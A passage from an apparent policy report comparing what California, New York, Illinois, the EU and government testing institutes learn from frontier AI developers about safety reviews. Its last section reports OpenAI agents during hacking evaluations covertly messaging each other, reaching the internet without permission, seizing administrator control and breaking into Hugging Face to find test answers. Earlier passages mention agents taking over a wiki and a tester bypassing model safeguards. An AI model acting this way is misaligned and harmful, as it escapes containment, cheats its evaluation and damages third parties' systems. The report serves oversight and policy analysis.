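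The guide describes SB 53's trust in developers more accurately than its verification of them. The law gives OES no express power to test a model, interview reviewers or demand the assessment behind a summary. The attorney general can investigate, but only once someone suspects a violation. The Legislature dropped the audits that would have been the main routine check.

### Amendments and federal law

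OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, changed its position after the Hugging Face break-in. In August 2026 it said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), proposes that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident, and the state could order an emergency shutdown or limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Independent testing during training would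 help most with in-house models, because an outsider would see the evidence while the company could still change its plans.

None of that is law yet. Newsom has signed two related bills that should make qualified assessors easier to find. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The November recommendations would go further by making independent assessment compulsory. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced another bill, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December (Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026).

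The definitions may change too. The California Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the Legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It accepted public comments until June, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations could miss a dangerous model that a company trained more efficiently, or cover one that had fallen well behind the frontier.

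Congress could override much of this. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. It also lets OES accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to California's. The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law in September 2026, according to Mission Local. AI Law Wiki's *News April 22 2026* (2026), a weak source, described a federal proposal with pre-emption provisions. If Congress pre-empted SB 53 without imposing a similar reporting duty, developers could stop sending the confidential summaries, and the public would have little way to know they had stopped.

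## What do New York, Illinois and the European Union require?

Companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice must send the EU's AI Office their full argument that a model's risk is acceptable, almost always without redactions, by about the day they release it. No American state requires as much. From 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois will receive roughly the same information as California, but companies will have less time to report incidents. From 2028, Illinois will also require a yearly report by an independent auditor.

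### New York's 72 hours

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 27 March 2026. Late amendments brought it close to California's SB 53. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two laws have identical requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports. New Yorkers will therefore read the same public risk summaries as Californians.

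Confidential reports will go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office will run one channel for incident reports and another for summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

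New York set a shorter deadline but kept California's narrow definition of an incident, according to a list published by IRMI, which provides reference material for insurers. That definition limits what the shorter deadline adds. An OES official said the Hugging Face break-in fell below California's threshold, so New York's law probably wouldn't have required a report of it either.

New York's office has some advantages over OES. It can adopt rules to implement the law, and might use them to specify what a summary must contain. Large developers must also register with the state, so the office will have a list of the companies required to send summaries and can notice when one doesn't. A local news account, *What rules has New York placed on AI?* (2025), said the office would also evaluate large developers and issue annual public reports.

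Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains that the office will enforce some provisions and the attorney general others. The law has no whistleblower provisions, so a reviewer who told the state about a disputed conclusion would have to rely on other laws for protection.

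### An auditor's opinion in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 follows the same pattern, with the state's Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security in place of California's OES. Large developers must send the agency the same kind of internal-use summaries on the same schedule, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). They must report incidents to both the agency and the attorney general. The 72-hour deadline starts when a company learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The company can't postpone it by waiting for its own investigation to finish, though the sponsor of a drug trial can do so under the FDA's 15-day rule.

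Illinois's new yearly audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have shown competence in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the auditor's payment can't depend on the result.

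Law firms describe the audit's scope differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, while DLA Piper (2026) says the audit covers only the section on safety frameworks. Under both readings, the auditor judges whether the company followed the rules, but a company can follow its framework exactly and still reach the wrong conclusion about a model.

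The auditor must also assess the company's "internal controls", including whether the senior people responsible for the framework have real authority. The law doesn't define "internal controls", and a good auditor could use this requirement to examine how executives treat objections from safety staff. Nothing else in the three states' laws covers that.

LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a summary of the Illinois bill, lists auditors' access among the subjects that the bill's audit rules cover. To check compliance properly, an auditor would need at least the unredacted framework and the records of how reviewers reached their decisions.

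Illinois officials will see less than the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* says the company keeps the unredacted version for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. On that reading, officials receive the same version of the report as the public. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* instead says that companies publish only a summary and give the state a copy of the report on request.

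Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the state's law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum penalties for the law that are the same as New York's.

### The European model report

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this group if training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. Article 55 requires the companies behind these models to assess and reduce the risks and to report serious incidents, but it doesn't specify the details.

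A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, details how developers can meet the EU AI Act's requirements. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the large Chinese developers are not on the list. They still have to obey the Act if they offer models it covers in Europe, but they can show compliance in another way, so the AI Office may never get a model report from them.

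The safety chapter, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, requires signatories to write a Safety and Security Model Report. Its most important part is headed "Reasons for proceeding" and has to contain:

- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin, which is the allowance for weak tests, failing safeguards and later improvements in the model
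- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would stop holding
- an account of how the company decided to go ahead, including whether outside evaluators or anyone else influenced the decision.

This is a full review conclusion, including the reasoning behind it. The second item is especially useful to a regulator because the company must state in advance what would change its conclusion. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains nearly the same requirement.

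In the rest of the report, the company must include all test results relevant to understanding the risks, explain how it ran and scored the tests, and compare the model's risks with and without safeguards. It must describe the limits of those safeguards and outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. It must also attach any available reports by outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. If it used no outside evaluators, it must justify that.

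These rules partly address the problem METR found at Anthropic, which had left much of the evidence out of its report. A signatory must also provide at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can see what the model did as well as its score. A sample of five would usually miss rare behaviour. If a model tries to evade monitoring in one of every 100 test runs, five random runs have only about a 5% chance of including an example (1 − 0.99^5), while 300 runs have about a 95% chance. However, the office can ask for more samples, and the company must volunteer any run that significantly affected its understanding of a risk.

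### When the report arrives

A signatory must give the AI Office the report by the time it places the model on the European market. It may remove only what national security law requires it to remove. The public gets a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late. It must still send its reasons for proceeding without delay in an interim report, along with anything that changes the wider picture of risk, such as a much more efficient way to train models. A company that releases a model on Monday 1 March 2027 could therefore send its reasons that day and most of the supporting evidence on 22 March.

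The Code doesn't make the company wait for a reply. The AI Office may know that a model is coming, because companies must notify the Commission about models that meet the systemic-risk threshold, but it has no set period to read the report and object before customers get access.

A company must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined its justification. A near miss can be enough, and so can a new testing method that suggests earlier tests were inaccurate. If the company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the justification, it must finish the new assessment before it puts the changed version on the market. It must also send an update at least every six months for each of its most capable models, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it is about as safe as one already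 assessed. Updates must reach the office within five business days of the company approving them.

Serious incidents have separate deadlines, which depend on the harm:

| What the model contributed to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
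| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The time limit starts when the company learns of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Unlike the American laws, the Code covers a serious cyberattack in which nobody is hurt.

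### The biological weapons finding

Suppose the developer in the biological weapons example, where two of seven reviewers wanted another month of testing, has signed the Code and releases its model in early 2028 in both the United States and Europe. The regulators would hold very different things:

| Regulator | What it would hold | When |
|---|---|---|
| New York's office | The public summary of the risk assessment | Release day |
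| Illinois's agency and attorney general | The public summary, then a redacted auditor's report on whether the company followed its rules | Release day, then possibly a year or more later |
| EU's AI Office | The full argument for accepting the risk, with test results and safeguards | Release day, with some evidence up to three weeks later |

New York and Illinois might also get a confidential summary about in-house use, if the company had assessed that separately.

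All of these documents could omit the two dissenters. The Code calls for an explanation of how the company made its decision, but not specifically for an account of any disagreement. A company could truthfully write that its review group had judged the safeguards adequate. In Illinois, an auditor might find the split while examining internal controls, but by then the extra month of testing would be of little use.

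The AI Office is better placed to find out whether a review was contested, because signatories must keep track of their key decisions on risk and provide that information if the office asks. Someone there would first have to suspect a disagreement. An official who had read the company's full argument could at least notice a poorly supported passage about the safeguards and ask who had objected to it. A two-paragraph summary would give the official little basis for asking.

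### Models that stay inside the company

The European system is weak on models used only inside a company, which the American states cover to some extent. A model report is due when a company puts a model on the market, but the Code sets no date for the AI Office to receive a report on a model the company uses only for its own research. Signatories do promise to assess risks throughout development, and the report on a released model must mention plans for its successors. Those plans could alert the office to a more dangerous model inside the company, but the report wouldn't include the review's conclusion about that model.

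The EU AI Act may not cover models that have not yet gone on the market, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably puts the Hugging Face break-in outside the Act's reporting rules. European Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* disagrees because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe, so its provider had duties under the Act.

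The Alliance's argument is reasonable for a released model that misbehaves in a test, but it doesn't help with unreleased models. For those, California's confidential summaries currently give a regulator more information than the Code guarantees, even though they contain little detail.

### What the AI Office can do

The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission, which the AI Office belongs to, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model and require a company to reduce its risks. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying in September, after the summer's incidents, that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

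Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum for a first violation in New York or Illinois. The Act also allows fines for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information, so a company that answers questions about a review carelessly risks one.

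The EU's AI Office may not have enough people to ask good questions. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure for all the office's AI safety staff. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone. They had assumed that only about five to 15 companies would fall under the rules, and warned that the computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. Even 15 companies sending two reports a year would produce 30 long technical documents, and staff would have to compare each one with the company's previous report.

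### The first requests

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models pose systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The office has also opened a whistleblower channel, through which it could learn about a disputed review if the company's report had played down the dispute.

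Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the questions covered security, outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and whether they run models in environments the models can't break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Drawing on the same report, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient.

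This is the best public evidence that someone in Brussels reads what companies send and asks for more. But it concerns incident response, and nothing public indicates that the inadequate documents were model reports. The Commission has also confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI about a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. Regnier warned that such reports "are not just a tick-box" but wouldn't say when the Commission received this one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

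The Commission doesn't appear to have published how many model reports it has received, whether they came on time, or whether it has ever challenged a company's reasons for accepting a risk. EU law requires it to protect companies' confidential information, which is a reason to withhold the reports but not the number it has received. New York and Illinois have no record to examine yet because their laws haven't taken effect.

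In early December the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the exemption. If the Commission adopts that view and the courts accept it, the AI Office would have a much stronger claim to see what companies conclude about models they haven't released.

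## What do government testing institutes learn from developers?

Developers usually give government testing institutes a model to test, but not their own conclusion about it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) run their own experiments and reach their own findings, sometimes before the model is released. No publicly known term of their arrangements requires a company to tell them what its safety review concluded or whether the reviewers disagreed.

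### Testing a model and reading a review

An institute with its own access to a model doesn't have to trust the company's summary. In the biological weapons example, an institute could repeat the tests of what the model can do and try to get past the safeguards. It might find a weakness that all seven reviewers missed.

The institute wouldn't learn that two of the reviewers had wanted another month of testing, or what worried them. If they suspected one filter, the institute might spend its limited time testing a different one.

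Outside testers may also have less access to the model than the developer's staff do. Anthropic runs its evaluations on its own infrastructure, while outside evaluators work through an API, the connection that customers' software uses to reach a model. Some questions are more about the company than the model. For example, to judge whether AI is speeding up a developer's research, an institute would need records of how the staff work.

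The FDA usually relies on a drug sponsor's data and reports rather than repeating the trial. An AI institute that runs its own tests, by contrast, can't tell from its results alone whether the company reached a different conclusion. If it also had the company's conclusion, it could compare the two and ask about any difference.

### CAISI's agreements

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the US Department of Commerce. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its earlier partnerships. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024.

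CAISI's agreements with developers let it test models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of advanced, unreleased models. Companies often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure the model's capabilities. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

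NIST also mentions "information-sharing", which could include a company's internal assessments. But the announcement doesn't list any documents that companies must hand over, and it doesn't state who may publish the results.

In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out a new executive order. Senator Ted Budd asked two White House officials in a letter on 26 June to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). It is unclear whether the pause has ended.

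Less is public about the UK institute's terms. It has tested OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and OpenAI included some of the institute's evaluations in the system card for GPT-6 Astra. The institute also publishes its own results, so the public can currently see more of its work than of CAISI's. Neither the system card nor those results show whether OpenAI gave the institute its internal reports.

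### Up to 30 days before release

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government early access to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their cyber abilities.

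The government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the company gives it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. A developer that plans to start sharing a model with partners on 1 March 2027 could give officials access from 30 January. The law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that a public launch typically follows the partner phase, so customers would probably wait longer. An earlier proposal would have given the government 90 days.

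Officials on this schedule could raise a concern while the company was still able to act on it. The EU's AI Office may not get a company's reasons for proceeding until the day of release, but the American order doesn't provide for officials to get those reasons, only for access to the model. The order tells officials to share their own assessments with developers "as appropriate" but has no clause asking developers for theirs. The government hasn't published the framework itself, which might include such a clause.

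The order also leaves out many dangerous models. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. The 30 days count back from a model's release to partners, so a company that planned to keep a model for its own staff would have no date to count from. It could still ask the government whether the model was covered.

British institutions may have reason to worry that the US government will get access to models before they do. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes the arrangement as an exclusive preview for the US government. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, says nobody outside knows whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework evidently hasn't ended British testing, since the UK institute published new results on OpenAI's models in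 December.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

The department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the letter ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

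The government didn't publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on export control rules, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without public consultation. It had used such letters for advanced chips, but never to control access to an AI model. Rozenshtein found the legal theory plausible, though he doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export.

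The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was:

- **The government's account.** David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.
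- **Anthropic's account.** A tester had found a narrow way round the safeguards, which exposed a few minor software vulnerabilities. The government had known about those vulnerabilities before the launch, and other companies' public models could find them too.

On either account, the information that prompted the letter came from a tester, not from Anthropic's safety review. A copy of the review could have shown officials whether Anthropic had considered this kind of weakness before release and why it had accepted the risk. The review might not have changed their minds, but they could have checked Anthropic's account against it. The models became available again on 1 July.

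OpenAI was more accommodating with its next model. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI said it had first "previewed our plans and the models' capabilities", and it had also told officials who the partners were. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which quotes OpenAI's statement, argues that companies can hardly treat the programme as voluntary after what happened to Anthropic. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar view from a different part of the political spectrum.

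The administration has shown that it can hold back a model. Its record is short, with one forced withdrawal and one delayed launch, but another developer would have good reason to comply with the next request. A licensing authority would ordinarily require an applicant to submit its evidence, whereas no public rule yet requires a company to send the administration its safety review.

### The withheld framework

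Officials finished the AI model evaluation framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing on 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The White House went through the framework with companies that day but wouldn't publish it, as Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

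The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The group complained in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the government had not disclosed the contents, the participating companies or the legal basis. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government reached an agreement with the group later in September but then declined to produce the key documents.

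The refusal came on 30 October with an index of what the government was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises it:

| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileged deliberations |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Privileged deliberations |
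| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

The messages date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners more than a month before the framework was finished. The government also said it had drawn the partners from confidential customer lists, which means companies had been giving it information about their customers as well as access to models.

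Protect Democracy had asked for the framework, the trusted partners, the legal authority, and the terms for joining a related clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It hadn't asked for companies' safety assessments, so the fact that none of the 30 records is described as one proves little.

There are good reasons to classify some of this material. If a company knew the NSA's exact tests, it could train a model to score below the threshold, and details of a model's hacking abilities could help an attacker. Neither reason obviously applies to a rule about which documents companies must send, when they must send them, and who may read them. California and the EU both publish such rules while keeping the documents confidential.

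### The UK test of OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. On 1 December the UK institute, AISI, published results that outsiders could compare with that rating. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes AISI's hardest simulated company network so far, which the institute built in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

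GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, and its median cost was $168.

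The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, which suggests that it is reliable at this task. If its true success rate on the network were 78%, it would succeed 12 times in a row only about one time in 20, so the true rate is probably higher. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI first released in June, suggests a large improvement within a few months.

But the conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company's defenders might notice an intruder during those five hours and lock it out. Even so, the National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

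The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. Its test closely matched one of the criteria for that rating in OpenAI's 2025 framework, which is that a model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The institute used a network that OpenAI hadn't designed, so the agreement is stronger evidence than another internal test would have been.

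The institute's testing is still evidence about only half of OpenAI's conclusion, the rating. To release the models, OpenAI also had to judge that its safeguards were adequate. The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled and warned that the results don't reflect how the public versions perform. Its tests could therefore have fully confirmed the rating without showing whether the release was wise.

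The comparison was also possible only because OpenAI had published its rating. If OpenAI had privately concluded that Astra was well below the threshold, the institute would have obtained the same results but might not have known that they contradicted the company's review. An institute may also reassure a government about a danger that the developer has already recognised, if its tests go badly because its staff have less practice with a new model.

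### What companies promise to tell governments

Some developers have voluntarily promised to share more than a model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Anthropic still lists among the commitments it is working towards. They agreed that when information was too sensitive to publish, they should still share it with trusted parties, including their home governments, "as appropriate". This could include the full conclusion of a safety review, but each company decides what is appropriate.

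Google DeepMind writes in the 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that it aims to inform the appropriate authorities if a model reaches one of the framework's danger thresholds and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The information may include test results and plans for reducing the risk.

In the biological weapons example, the developer decided that its safeguards were adequate. Google DeepMind's wording refers to "unmitigated" risk, so under it the developer could conclude that the risk was mitigated and that it had nothing to tell the government. The two dissenting reviewers thought the safeguards needed more testing, but the company's majority view would determine whether officials heard about the model at all. A promise to report every model that reached a threshold, whatever the company thought of its safeguards, would avoid this problem.

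Anthropic came closer to that in its 2024 policy, which promised to notify a relevant US government body if a model needed stronger protections than ASL-2, the company's standard set at the time. Under that policy, the developer in the example would have had to send a notice, because a model that seriously helps with a biological weapon would need stronger protections. The notice could have been brief, and Anthropic didn't promise to include its reasoning. In its July 2026 summary of its commitments, Anthropic lists the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, outside reviewers and the public as readers of its Risk Reports, but no government agency, though officials can read the public version.

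OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 shows that a company may brief officials without a specific written promise to do so. The government presumably learned a lot about what the model could do. OpenAI didn't disclose whether it also explained why it considered the model safe to release, or whether anyone on its Safety Advisory Group had disagreed.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In June 2026, days before the Commerce Department's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to be able to stop or discourage the release of a model if third-party assessment showed unacceptable risks, as Rozenshtein recounts. In November he outlined broader legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would place evaluators inside frontier labs, require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps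 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

A resident evaluator could learn things an institute testing through an API can't. In the biological weapons example, an evaluator with a desk in the building and a right to attend the review would hear the two objections before the chief executive decided. They could also find out about a model the company never planned to release, and the waiting period would give them time to examine it before it influenced its successor.

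How much an evaluator learned would depend heavily on the terms of access, as the dispute over OpenAI's embedded assessors shows. An evaluator who could use the models but not attend meetings or read internal reports would learn little more than CAISI does. A law could set the terms so that the company couldn't narrow them later.

Sacks dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, for instance with rules only established companies can afford. Amodei runs one of the richest AI companies, so it is fair to ask who would bear the cost. But the rules would bind Anthropic too, and limiting them to frontier developers would spare most small firms. Whether resident evaluators would catch mistakes is a separate question.

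Evaluators who spend months beside a company's researchers may lose some of their independence, because they may come to share the researchers' assumptions or hope to work there later. Regular rotation would reduce that risk, but evaluators would leave just as they had learned how the company works. Each evaluator working inside the company would also be one more person who could leak or steal valuable secrets.

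The events of June also raise the concern that an administration with its own people inside every lab, and the power to stop training, could use both against a company it disliked. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when Commerce sent its letter. Amodei had asked in June for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure and let companies challenge a restriction in court. Those limits would make it safer to give resident evaluators full access, because officials would have to publicly defend how they used the information.

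## Who was told when OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems?

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI told Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that OpenAI's agents had probably broken into its systems the week before. OpenAI told the public a day later. California officials say no law required the disclosure. Some OpenAI employees had seen warning signs since late May, but the people leading the company's response in early July either didn't know about the signs or didn't understand what they meant. Separately, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal in June, and the Australian government didn't hear about it until September.

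### From the first signs to the public disclosure

The agents were AI models that used software tools to work through tasks on their own. OpenAI was testing how well they could hack, in closed environments and with some safeguards switched off. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, with fewer safeguards than the version customers use. The agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, then looked for the test's answers in other organisations' systems.

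The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and its shorter account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents start leaving each other messages on an internal software service | Nobody at OpenAI, as far as its account shows |
| Around 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team sees both the messages and the internet access |
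| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff, who advise that stopping it "was not required" |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have gained administrator control of the service | The leaders handling the incident |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which shuts the intruder out |
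| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public, but not who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement | The public |

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It didn't yet know that its own agents were the attackers. Nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI told Hugging Face whose agents they were.

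OpenAI was describing its own conduct while state investigations were already under way. Its account of the May sighting and the June advice is fairly credible, because both make the company look bad. Outsiders have had little chance to check what it left out. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published their own investigation the same day, but Mission Local reports that they had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated the problem. Mission Local gives the period they could examine as 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July. Either way, they could not examine what OpenAI's staff had seen in May.

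### When each recipient heard

JFrog, the company that makes the internal software service, was the first outsider to hear anything. On 6 July, as is routine in computer security, OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw the agents had exploited so that the company could fix it. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say whether JFrog also learned that AI agents had found the flaw.

It is not publicly known when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt a release, first heard about these incidents. OpenAI said the committee is overseeing the investigation. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier failures to contain agents. If the SSC was told about the 5 July incident at once, it could have asked why OpenAI was restarting hacking evaluations two days later. OpenAI is now writing rules on which teams must respond when agents misbehave and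 who can stop a run. Its published description of those rules mentions notifying affected parties "where appropriate", but doesn't specify a point at which staff must tell the SSC.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. "The start" could mean the public disclosure or some earlier private contact. His office and the Delaware attorney general's were entitled to regular meetings with OpenAI, but what they discussed is not public.

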